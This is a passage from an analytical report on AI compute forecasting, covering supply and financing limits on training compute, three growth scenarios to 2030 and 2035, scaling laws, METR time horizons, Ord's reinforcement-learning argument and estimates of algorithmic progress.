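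AI companies can no longer get much more high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging by outbidding other buyers. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic. AI companies could still divert more logic capacity from phones and other computers. For more memory and packaging, manufacturers have to build new capacity, so supply depends on how long factories take to build.

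Among the supply constraints, training data has the widest range of estimates. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text and would grow by 50% by 2030, and that images, audio and video might triple the usable total. It said AI-generated text could add much more, but called this speculative. *Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic, arguing that natural text will run out around when growth in training compute slows, between 2027 and 2029. Reinforcement learning depends less on existing text, but *Slowdown After 2028* points to signs that it mostly brings out abilities the model already has. If so, it might not replace the missing data.

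Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, again found that the trends could continue to the end of the decade. It listed shortages of chips or energy, tight regulation and a change in investors' mood among the most credible reasons they might not. The 2024 study had not considered whether anyone would choose to pay the hundreds of billions of dollars such a run would need.

### Who pays

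So far companies have been willing to pay. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up capital spending, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and equipment, at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and their guidance for the whole year comes to $720–740 billion. These totals include some spending on things other than AI.

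Their other businesses no longer bring in enough cash to cover this. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports an Epoch AI analysis of these four companies and Oracle that found capital spending growing about 70% a year and cash from operations 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash in the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in. A year earlier, they had a surplus of $36.4 billion. Microsoft still had a surplus of $18.6 billion, too little to cover the others' shortfall.

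From now on, more of the money has to come from lenders and shareholders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, using the AI laboratory Anthropic as its example. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure programme in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the programme. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the debt, and the lenders have a claim on the chips if the payments stop.

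Most of these lenders, however, were also relying on Broadcom, which supplies the chips and agreed to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The remaining $4.5 billion had no such support, and investors charged 8.5% interest on it, compared with 5.75% on most of the supported debt. Google gave similar guarantees for the data centres. The example shows that lenders will finance a young laboratory when a rich supplier shares the risk. How long the growth can last then depends partly on the suppliers' own finances, and Google had negative cash flow in the same year.

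Some people in the industry already think capital is the main bottleneck. Nvidia's chief executive estimates that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. At that price, the 6 gigawatts in the 2024 power calculation would cost up to $300 billion, which is close to Carey's ceiling of 1% of US GDP.

### When the laboratories run out of other people's compute

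The leading laboratories have increased their compute faster than the supply of chips has grown by using a larger share of that supply. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's own compute had been growing about 4x a year, while the world total tripled in 2025.

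He then works through a simple example in which the two laboratories start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute quadruples every year while the total triples. Their share grows by a factor of 4/3 each year, reaching 27% after one year, 36% after two, then 47%, 63% and 84%. After about five and a half years it would pass 100%, which is impossible. The result is quite sensitive to how fast the total grows. If the total grows 2.5x a year, the rate at which sales of new capacity are growing, their share would reach 100% in about three and a half years.

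Other forecasters also expected compute to concentrate. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that each of the two or three largest companies would hold 15–20% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027, up from 5–10% when it was written. Two such companies would together hold 30–40%, about the same as the 36% in You's example after two years.

Once the laboratories' share of the world's AI compute stops rising, their compute can grow only as fast as the world total. For it to keep growing 4x a year, purchases of AI compute would eventually have to grow 4x a year too. Each dollar buys about 1.49x as much performance as the year before, so spending would have to grow by 4/1.49, or about 2.7x a year. If AI capital spending is $1 trillion in 2027, a plausible figure, it would have to reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030. A trillion dollars is almost 1%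 of the world's current annual output, so AI spending would equal nearly a fifth of that output by 2030 and about half by 2031.

Either growth slows or the economy becomes far larger. You adds that a slowdown need not mean an abrupt stop. Even if companies spent the same amount on chips every year, the stock of chips would keep growing for years and the chips would keep improving.

### Three ways the growth might last longer

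One reply is that companies can build faster. xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with a typical one to two years. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and a government could pay for a crash programme. These measures help most with data centres. Chip factories are harder to rush, and TSMC's plant in Arizona is expected to take about three years to build. Building faster also means spending the money sooner, without reducing the total cost.

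Laboratories can also devote more of their compute to training. Epoch AI thought in 2025 that this could sustain growth of 5x a year for another one to two years even if investment slowed. Final training runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. Raising that share to half would provide five times as much training compute, equal to one year's growth, but OpenAI could do this only once and would have fewer chips left for experiments. Customers want more compute too. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that the number of tokens the world can serve is growing 3–4x a year, while demand is growing about 10x.

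The remaining reply is that AI itself could make the economy grow fast enough to pay for continued growth in training compute. In 2018, Carey thought that OpenAI's trend could last much beyond a decade only if economic output grew tenfold or more each year, which he called "a really extreme scenario". Compute now grows more slowly, so the economy would not have to grow that fast, but it would still have to grow far faster than it ever has. Anthropic's annual rate of revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026, so demand for these systems is rising quickly. But that is one company's sales, and much of the money may have come out of other spending.

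Using this reply to argue for preparation is also somewhat circular, because it assumes AI systems that have already transformed the economy. If such systems arrive, the time for preparing will largely be over, and projecting compute for the years afterwards adds little.

### Three scenarios

The three scenarios for the compute used in the largest training run all start at the end of 2026 and differ in how soon these limits take effect.

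| Scenario | Growth per year | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained growth | 5x | 625x | 2 million x |
| Slowing growth | 5x in 2027, then 2.5x | 78x | 7,600x |
| Flat spending | 1.5x | 5x | 38x |

Each multiple is the product of the yearly growth factors. In the slowing-growth case, for example, training compute grows 5x in one year and 2.5x in each of the next three, so by the end of 2030 it has grown by a factor of 5 × 2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5, or about 78.

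Sustained growth continues the trend in training compute for frontier language models since 2020. Extending the estimate for Grok 4 at 5x a year gives about 5 × 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026. Colossus 2 could do that in roughly 100 days at 40% utilisation, so a run of that size is at least physically possible. Four more years at the same rate multiply compute by 625, giving 3 × 10^30 FLOP in 2030, about 15 times what Epoch AI estimated in 2024 would be feasible by then. If the largest run at the end of 2026 is no bigger than Grok 4's, the same growth gives 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030, much closer to Epoch AI's estimate.

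After 2030 the scenario becomes very hard to believe without an economic transformation. A run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP is about 1% of what the world's AI chips could do in 2026, assuming an average of 30 million H100-equivalents in operation. If runs grow 5x a year and the world's AI compute grows 2.5x, that share doubles every year, reaching about 20% by the end of 2030 and 100% during 2033.

The slowing scenario assumes one more year of growth at the present rate because laboratories can still shift compute towards training and lengthen their runs a little. After that, the compute used in the largest run grows at the same rate as the supply of new chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023. This fits the spending data, in which spending grows 1.7x a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49x,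 for a combined rate of about 2.5x. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months, or about 2.5x a year.

Even 2.5x may be too high. Epoch AI sees some evidence that chip sales have slowed further since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. A week after publishing that evidence, Epoch AI reported in its *Data Insights* that the total computing power of the Google chips Broadcom shipped had doubled in one quarter, partly because the newer chips were more powerful.

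Flat spending assumes that developers spend the same amount on their largest training run each year, so compute grows only through better chips, at about 1.5x a year. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows that analysts expect hyperscalers' capital spending to rise from $777 billion in 2026 to $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stay roughly flat at $1.1 to $1.2 trillion until 2030. Oracle expects its capital spending to fall in its 2029 financial year, according to UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026).

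Analysts' forecasts are weak evidence because they have recently been far too low. The Next Web (2026) reports that the consensus forecast for 2026 spending rose from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion by July. But spending could also fall rather than level off. S&P Global (2026) describes investment cycles that overshoot and are followed by lower investment. If AI investment followed this pattern, the largest training runs could stay the same size for several years, or shrink.

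### Telling a slowdown from a pause

Chip sales and spending plans are better early signs of which scenario is under way than the largest training run, because developers no longer disclose the size of that run. If the computing power of chips sold each quarter grows much less than 2.5x a year for longer than one chip generation, the slowing scenario's projection is probably too high. If that growth speeds up again, the chip supply can support faster growth in training compute for longer.

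Spending plans can be a misleading guide to growth in compute. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending guidance by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, so the cut did not reflect a loss of interest. Spending can also rise without adding compute. Josh You notes that the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in 2026, so a laboratory could spend 30% more and get only the same number of hours.

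## Working out what more compute buys in capability

The three scenarios project only the compute used in the largest training run. Researchers have several ways to estimate a model's capability from its training compute. The most precise one predicts how well the model will guess the next word, but people preparing for AI need to know what useful skills it will have, and the methods for predicting those are much less precise.

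### The Chinchilla formula

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and training compute. For a language model, the error is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A prediction that gives the right token a 100% chance scores 0, and one that gives it a 14% chance scores about 2. Perplexity, the measure Pachocki proposed, is e raised to the power of this error.

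The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this to the results:

error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even an ideal predictor would make, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra error from limited training data. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

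Hoffmann and colleagues wanted the formula mainly to decide how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. Earlier researchers had recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times the size on only 1.8 times the data. The new results favoured increasing both in equal proportion. To test this, the team trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a test of exam questions from many subjects, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher. Training compute is therefore a good guide to performance only when developers divide it well between size and data.

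For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula predicts an error of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a hundred times the compute is enough for ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. The size term shrinks to 10^−0.34 = 0.46 of its old value and the data term to 10^−0.28 = 0.52. Together they fall from 0.247 to 0.124, which halves the error above the floor of 1.69 but reduces the total error by only about 6%, from 1.94 to 1.81.

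The published values were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in one of the original charts and fitted the formula again. It found that the original team's software had stopped before reaching the best fit, and that rounding had made the printed values worse. The original confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. With the corrected exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, a hundredfold increase in compute leaves 44% of the error above the floor instead of half. The rise in the floor from 1.69 to 1.82 matters more, because it lowers the estimate of Chinchilla's own error above the floor from 0.25 to 0.16. How much improvement is left is therefore uncertain, although the rate of improvement is known fairly well.

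The advice on dividing a budget is better supported than the predicted errors. *Chinchilla Scaling* supports the original recommendation of about 20 tokens per parameter, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows mathematically why this ratio should hardly change as budgets grow, because the two exponents are nearly equal and their effects on the ratio almost cancel. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), however, reports that the Chinchilla formula, when fitted to smaller runs, predicted the errors of larger runs less accurately as the gap in compute widened. The largest budget in the original fixed-budget experiments was 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a billionth of what the sustained growth scenario reaches in 2030.

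The formula also assumes that the developer can find enough new text. One of the original projections was that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 1.75 × 10^28 FLOP and 292 trillion tokens. The sustained growth scenario passes that much compute during 2027, and the tokens would be nearly three-quarters of the text supply in 2030, by Epoch AI's low estimate.

### Why a lower error doesn't name the new skills

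The error is an average over all kinds of text, so it can fall while a particular ability stays the same or gets worse. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Jurassic-1, a larger model trained with a little over half as much compute. Chinchilla predicted text better in 14 of 16 collections, but did worse on the other two, which were mathematics problems and chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system.

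Small improvements in accuracy can also greatly increase a model's chance of finishing a long task. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake at any step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes the task 13% of the time. If the failure rate per step halves to 1%, it succeeds 37% of the time, and if it halves again, 61%. A test that scored only the finished task would seem to show a sudden new skill, even though each step had improved steadily. Real models can correct some of their mistakes, so the arithmetic isn't exact, but it shows why a forecaster might predict a model's error well and still be surprised by what the model can do. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay on why the company expected rapid progress, says that large models differ from small ones in kind, with "sudden, unpredictable changes".

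And the formula covers only pre-training, so it misses whatever the later stages add.

### Comparing past jumps

The simplest way round these problems is to assume that an increase in compute will improve capability about as much as a similar increase did in the past. Anthropic reasoned this way in a footnote to its essay. GPT-3 had improved on GPT-2 mostly because it used about 250 times more compute, and the company guessed that the best models of early 2023 used another 50 times more than GPT-3. It expected compute to grow by a further factor of 1,000 over the next five years. Staff who knew these systems well felt that such a large jump could lead to human-level performance on most tasks, and the company put the chance of broadly human-level AI within ten years at more than 10%.

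The compute half of this forecast has been accurate so far. GPT-4 came out within a week of the essay, and by July 2025 Grok 4 had used about 24 times as much training compute as GPT-4. On a logarithmic scale, that is 46% of the predicted increase in 47% of the forecast period.

Whether more compute would bring a similar jump in capability depends on how the jump is measured. In orders of magnitude, a 1,000x increase in compute is a quarter larger than the 250x increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3. By the Chinchilla formula, however, it would reduce the error only about a quarter as much, because much less error would be left to remove. The compute data don't show which comparison is right. Anthropic admitted that it was relying on informed intuition, and said that nearly all its internal disagreement was over this step from compute to capability. It also left algorithmic progress out of the calculation,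 and including it would make the jump larger.

I would give this method some weight for a jump about as large as those already seen, and much less for a jump several times larger.

### One scale for many tests

Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, provide a more systematic measure, but each is useful only for a while, because early models all score near zero on a hard one and later models all score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. It estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, choosing the values that best fit all the results. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared using overlapping results from other models. The scale's zero point and the size of a point are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

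Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. The rate for models without reasoning is 6 points a year. Training compute for frontier language models grew 5x a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, so each tenfold increase in compute went with a gain of about 20 points. If compute for non-reasoning models grew at the same rate, their gain was about 9 points per tenfold increase.

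The difference is a reason not to treat either number as the effect of training compute alone. Reasoning models also benefit from reinforcement learning and much more inference compute, and both kinds of model benefit from better algorithms. The table still uses the 20 points to show how much the choice of compute scenario could matter, assuming that all of the recent gain came from training compute. For comparison, it also gives the error above the floor that would remain under the corrected Chinchilla formula.

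| Scenario | Compute by end of 2030 | Error above the floor that remains | Gain in index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained growth | 625x | 32% | 56 |
| Slowing growth | 78x | 46% | 38 |
| Flat spending | 5x | 75% | 14 |

Compute in the first scenario ends up eight times higher than in the second, but the gain on the index is only 50% larger. The gains in the lower two rows are probably too small, because methods would keep improving even if spending stopped growing. Like the average error, the index doesn't show which skills a gain of 14 or 56 points would bring.

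### Measuring capability in working hours

Time horizons are easier for a non-specialist to picture. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model is expected to succeed half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, uses more than a hundred software tasks and also gives a horizon for 80% success.

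Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the calculation. METR times people on each task and runs each model about eight times on the same task. It then fits an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. A horizon of 12 hours means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks of this kind that take an expert 12 hours, however long the model takes. It doesn't mean that the model works unattended for 12 hours, or that it could replace someone for a day and a half.

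METR measured the horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, an hour for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3x a year. In January 2026 it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a commentary on that update, points out that the estimated rate of progress became much faster. METR's doubling time for models since 2024 was then 89 days, or 17x growth a year, while later estimates are nearer four months, or 8x a year.

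Training compute can't explain all of the growth in models' horizons. GPT-5's horizon was about 60 times GPT-4's, yet its final training run used less than ten times as much compute as GPT-4's. Comparing models within one family, such as Llama or Qwen, gives a cleaner test of what compute contributes.

Making a task ten times longer does not always make it harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This easy range does not fully explain the fast growth in time horizons since 2023. The best models crossed it before 2025, when the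 horizon was doubling about every six months, and growth was faster over the next year, when the tasks were getting harder.

Then METR ran out of long tasks. To locate the horizon, METR has to fit the curve to tasks both shorter and longer than it, including some that the model usually fails. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the original tasks, so it could report only "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March 2026. After that, the chart could no longer show whether growth was speeding up or slowing down.

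METR's replacement came in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

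A related objection is that benchmark tasks are too clearly defined. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google actually use AI, and finds that models can handle much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart implies. The horizon at 80% success inside OpenAI also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating the chart would predict. Naam thinks benchmarks favour clearly defined tasks because a computer has to be able to mark them. Five months at one company is a short record, though, and staff may hand over messier work as the models improve, which would hold the success rate down. The objection casts more doubt on how long a task models can do today than on whether they are improving.

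### What Garfinkel's objection got right

Everything so far assumes that fast growth in compute is a reason to expect more capable systems. Garfinkel argued in 2019 that OpenAI's data could just as easily be a reason to lower those expectations. People had already seen how much AI had improved. If they then learned that compute had grown much faster than they thought, they should conclude that each increase in compute had improved AI less than they thought.

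This correction can be large. Suppose someone in 2018 believed that compute had grown sevenfold since 2012, in line with Moore's law, and then learned that it had grown 300,000-fold. The progress they had seen was the same, but it had taken 5.5 orders of magnitude more compute instead of 0.85, so each order of magnitude had produced less than a sixth of the progress they had assumed.

Garfinkel added that people must also have overestimated how long the growth could last, since spending that rises faster reaches its limits sooner. If compute was a main driver of progress, he expected progress to slow "pretty soon", at a disappointing level. He considered this the default reading because people interpret similar trends in other fields this way. When drug companies spend exponentially more on research and new drugs arrive no faster, nobody concludes that breakthroughs are imminent. He thought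 anyone who wanted to treat AI differently needed to explain why.

Garfinkel sketched one possible explanation. If there is some amount of compute at which a system could match the human brain, and if developers will reach it before growth stops, then faster growth brings that date forward. But the argument works only if that much compute is also nearly sufficient, and Garfinkel thought it very difficult to make all the parts convincing. Even then, OpenAI's data would mainly change the estimate of when developers would reach the threshold, perhaps in five years instead of ten, rather than whether the threshold mattered. He also noted that the data described only the best-funded projects. If progress depends more on how much compute a typical talented researcher has, the record runs provide little evidence about it.

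His point about sustainability has held up, since growth in the largest runs slowed after 2017. But compute kept growing several-fold a year for most of a decade, which is longer than "soon" suggests.

The forecast that progress would slow has turned out to be wrong. GPT-3 and GPT-4 came after it, and since 2024 the capabilities index has risen faster than it does for models without reasoning, even though training compute is growing more slowly than it did in 2018. This doesn't refute the narrower claim that people in 2018 had overestimated the returns to compute. That claim corrected their beliefs about the past, and it was probably sound for anyone who had judged the progress accurately. The mistake was to assume that returns would stay low. Researchers found new uses for compute, first in much larger language models and then in reasoning, and these gave higher returns than the old ones.

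### Ord on reinforcement learning

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that the newest of these uses will soon become too expensive. He thinks pre-training stopped scaling up in about 2024, and that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning have since driven progress less efficiently. The small difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 fits his claim about pre-training, at least for OpenAI. The 5x trend in total training compute doesn't contradict that claim, because the total includes reinforcement learning.

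In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord examined where the gains from reasoning models came from. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reasons at length, with the earlier model he assumed it was built on. He plotted the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, which gave a rising line, and measured how far the older model fell below that line. This distance is the improvement that training produced for answers of equal length, and the rest of the improvement came from writing more.

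| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longer reasoning took up to 30 times as many tokens. A company pays for training once but pays for these tokens every time somebody uses the model. The comparison covers only one pair of models. Epoch AI's researchers had earlier attributed about half of the gain to each source, but they had not fully allowed for the reasoning model writing about twice as much even with reasoning switched off.

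*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord) examines what happens when developers do more of this training. OpenAI had published two charts for o1, its first reasoning model, that showed scores on a mathematics competition rising along a nearly straight line as compute was multiplied. Using 100 times more inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The line for reinforcement learning is half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many orders of magnitude. Matching a 10x increase in inference compute takes 100x more reinforcement learning, and matching a 100x increase takes 10,000x more.

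Pre-training gives much better returns than reinforcement learning. Other researchers had estimated that 100x more training compute, about one step in the series from GPT-1 to GPT-4, improves a model as much as 1,000x more inference compute. Ord concludes that matching one such step would take about 1,000,000x more reinforcement learning compute, because reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain. This is partly because the model learns so little from each attempt. In pre-training it gets a correction for every token, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens before it gets feedback on whether the answer was right.

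Developers could accept such poor returns because they started with very little reinforcement learning. If it takes 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training amount, or by about 9%. Once the two are equal, as they seem to have been for Grok 4, judging by xAI's own chart, a tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11, or 5.5x. After that, each further tenfold increase raises the total almost tenfold. Ord expected one or two more jumps from scaling reinforcement learning by 10x or 100x, after which further gains would require much larger increases in total compute. In a later discussion he said he expected perhaps a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

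The most important reply from people who commented on his essays is that laboratories have no reason to make one inefficient method a million times bigger when they can look for a better one. Someone making an argument like his in 2023, as pre-training was running into its limits, would have missed reasoning models. Another reply is that the cost may be justified, since one very expensive answer to an open research problem could be worth more than many cheap answers to easy ones. The first reply depends on inventions nobody can name yet. Relying on such inventions has worked twice in recent years, which is encouraging, but two cases are a small sample.

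The results from 2026 show no slowdown so far. METR spent August to October inside Anthropic with access to data on unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster compute growth was not the cause, and attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. It foresaw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this forecast and had changed its mind about it several times.

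There are good reasons to be careful with this result. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful from the public version, the measure covers tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the finding but concedes that the released models alone could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change in the rate otherwise. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

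Ord's forecast was about 2027 and later, so none of this tests it, but it does count against the idea that slower growth in compute must soon mean slower progress. *METR time horizons now 10x year* also expected slower progress in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. If the index is still rising by 14 points a year at the end of 2027, and laboratories have not found a new use for compute, Ord's account of the returns will look too pessimistic.

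### Rising with compute, and rising cheaply

Much of this disagreement goes away once the claim that capability rises with compute is separated from the claim that it rises with little extra compute. Ord's charts are evidence for the first claim and against the second. Capability keeps rising over several orders of magnitude, but each equal step takes a multiple of the compute needed for the one before. The index shows the same pattern. Training costs rise 3.5x a year while the best score rises 14 points, so each additional point at the frontier has come with about a 9% increase in the cost of the largest runs. At that rate, ten more points would mean about 2.4 times the cost, and fifty points about 90 times.

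The case for preparing depends only on the weaker claim, as long as somebody is willing to pay for the compute. If returns are poor, the case also depends heavily on the spending projections, because a company that stops multiplying its budget loses most of the further gains from compute. Poor returns also affect who gets a capability first. If a model can do something dangerous only with 100 times the usual inference compute, a well-funded user could use that capability long before everyone else could afford it. A safety test that allowed the model only an ordinary amount of reasoning would miss the capability.

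A developer can set a benchmark record with a better model or by letting the same model think for longer. Comparing models at an equal number of tokens separates these two effects. On tests of programming and science questions, Ord found that OpenAI's o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same score. GPT-5 was therefore better with the same number of tokens, by about as much as he would expect from ten times more reinforcement learning.

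## Accounting for better algorithms and AI-assisted research

If training compute grows 5x a year and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance to a third each year, effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15x a year. Over four years, to the end of 2030, effective compute would grow about 51,000x, compared with 625x for training compute alone. If algorithms improved 10x a year, which is within the range of serious estimates, effective compute would grow over six million times. So a forecast depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving, and on whether they would keep improving if compute stopped growing.

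### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Researchers have to infer algorithmic progress from past models because they can't count it directly, as they can chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways to do this. One is to choose a level of performance and measure how fast the training compute needed to reach it fell across successive models. The other is to fit an equation to many models at once and attribute to algorithms whatever improvement the growth in compute doesn't explain.

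The standard historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted an equation covering pre-training from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. That is 2^(12/8), or 2.8x a year, which people usually round to 3x. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) later put many benchmarks on one scale and got estimates that were higher but broadly consistent with earlier work.

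*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates algorithmic progress from time horizons, which also reflect training after pre-training. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where methods stay the same while size and compute vary, ten times the compute multiplied the time horizon by about 2.8. Horizons were growing roughly 3.3x a year, which would have required compute to grow about 14x a year if nothing else had improved. Compute had grown only about 4x a year, so algorithms supplied the remaining factor of about 3.5 (95% interval: 2x to 37x).

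The highest estimates measure how quickly developers catch up with a capability that already exists. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a non-profit that studies extreme risks from AI, used models from 2023 to 2025. For each level on a benchmark index, it drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. The compute needed to reach a given level fell 16x a year on the median line and 60x a year on a weighted average. In the comments on the full post, the author preferred the median because outliers affect it less.

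Matching an existing capability is easier than reaching it first, partly because a developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the model it copied while using about 3% of the training compute. A catch-up rate measures how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls, which matters for any law that relies on a compute threshold. Multiplying that rate by the 5x growth in the largest training runs would probably overstate how fast the most capable models improve.

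All of these estimates are uncertain. Fitting a trend line to a handful of models can give absurd results, such as 30,000x a year. Researchers' equations often rely on the assumption that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI article and worked on several of the estimates, says this assumption could make one of his own estimates up to nine times too fast. His best guess for training as a whole is 10x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x, though he says it might change from day to day.

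### Gains that appear only at large scale

Ho also doubts that a stream of new algorithms could explain such a pace. At 10x a year, the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would have brought a millionfold gain in efficiency, but the designs of the two models don't look different enough for that. He thinks better training data accounts for much of the gain. Some inventions may also save more compute as training runs get larger.

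Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by retraining older designs. They took a small modern transformer, undid its improvements one at a time, and compared it with an LSTM, a type of network common in language models before the transformer. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than half, and all of them together cut it by a factor of less than 10.

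The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, however, grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a low standard of prediction and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to typical compute budgets for notable models in 2023, the team estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. Hoffmann and colleagues' better balance between model size and data reduced it by another 3.7x, and all other improvements reduced it by 2.6x. Together these gains come to about 3,400x since 2012, or 2.1x a year, and nearly all of the total depends on scale.

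This makes the measured rate of progress hard to interpret. A mixture-of-experts transformer is about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer at any size. If a developer trained ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers without inventing anything, their advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer would stay the same. Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from scaling up a few old inventions.

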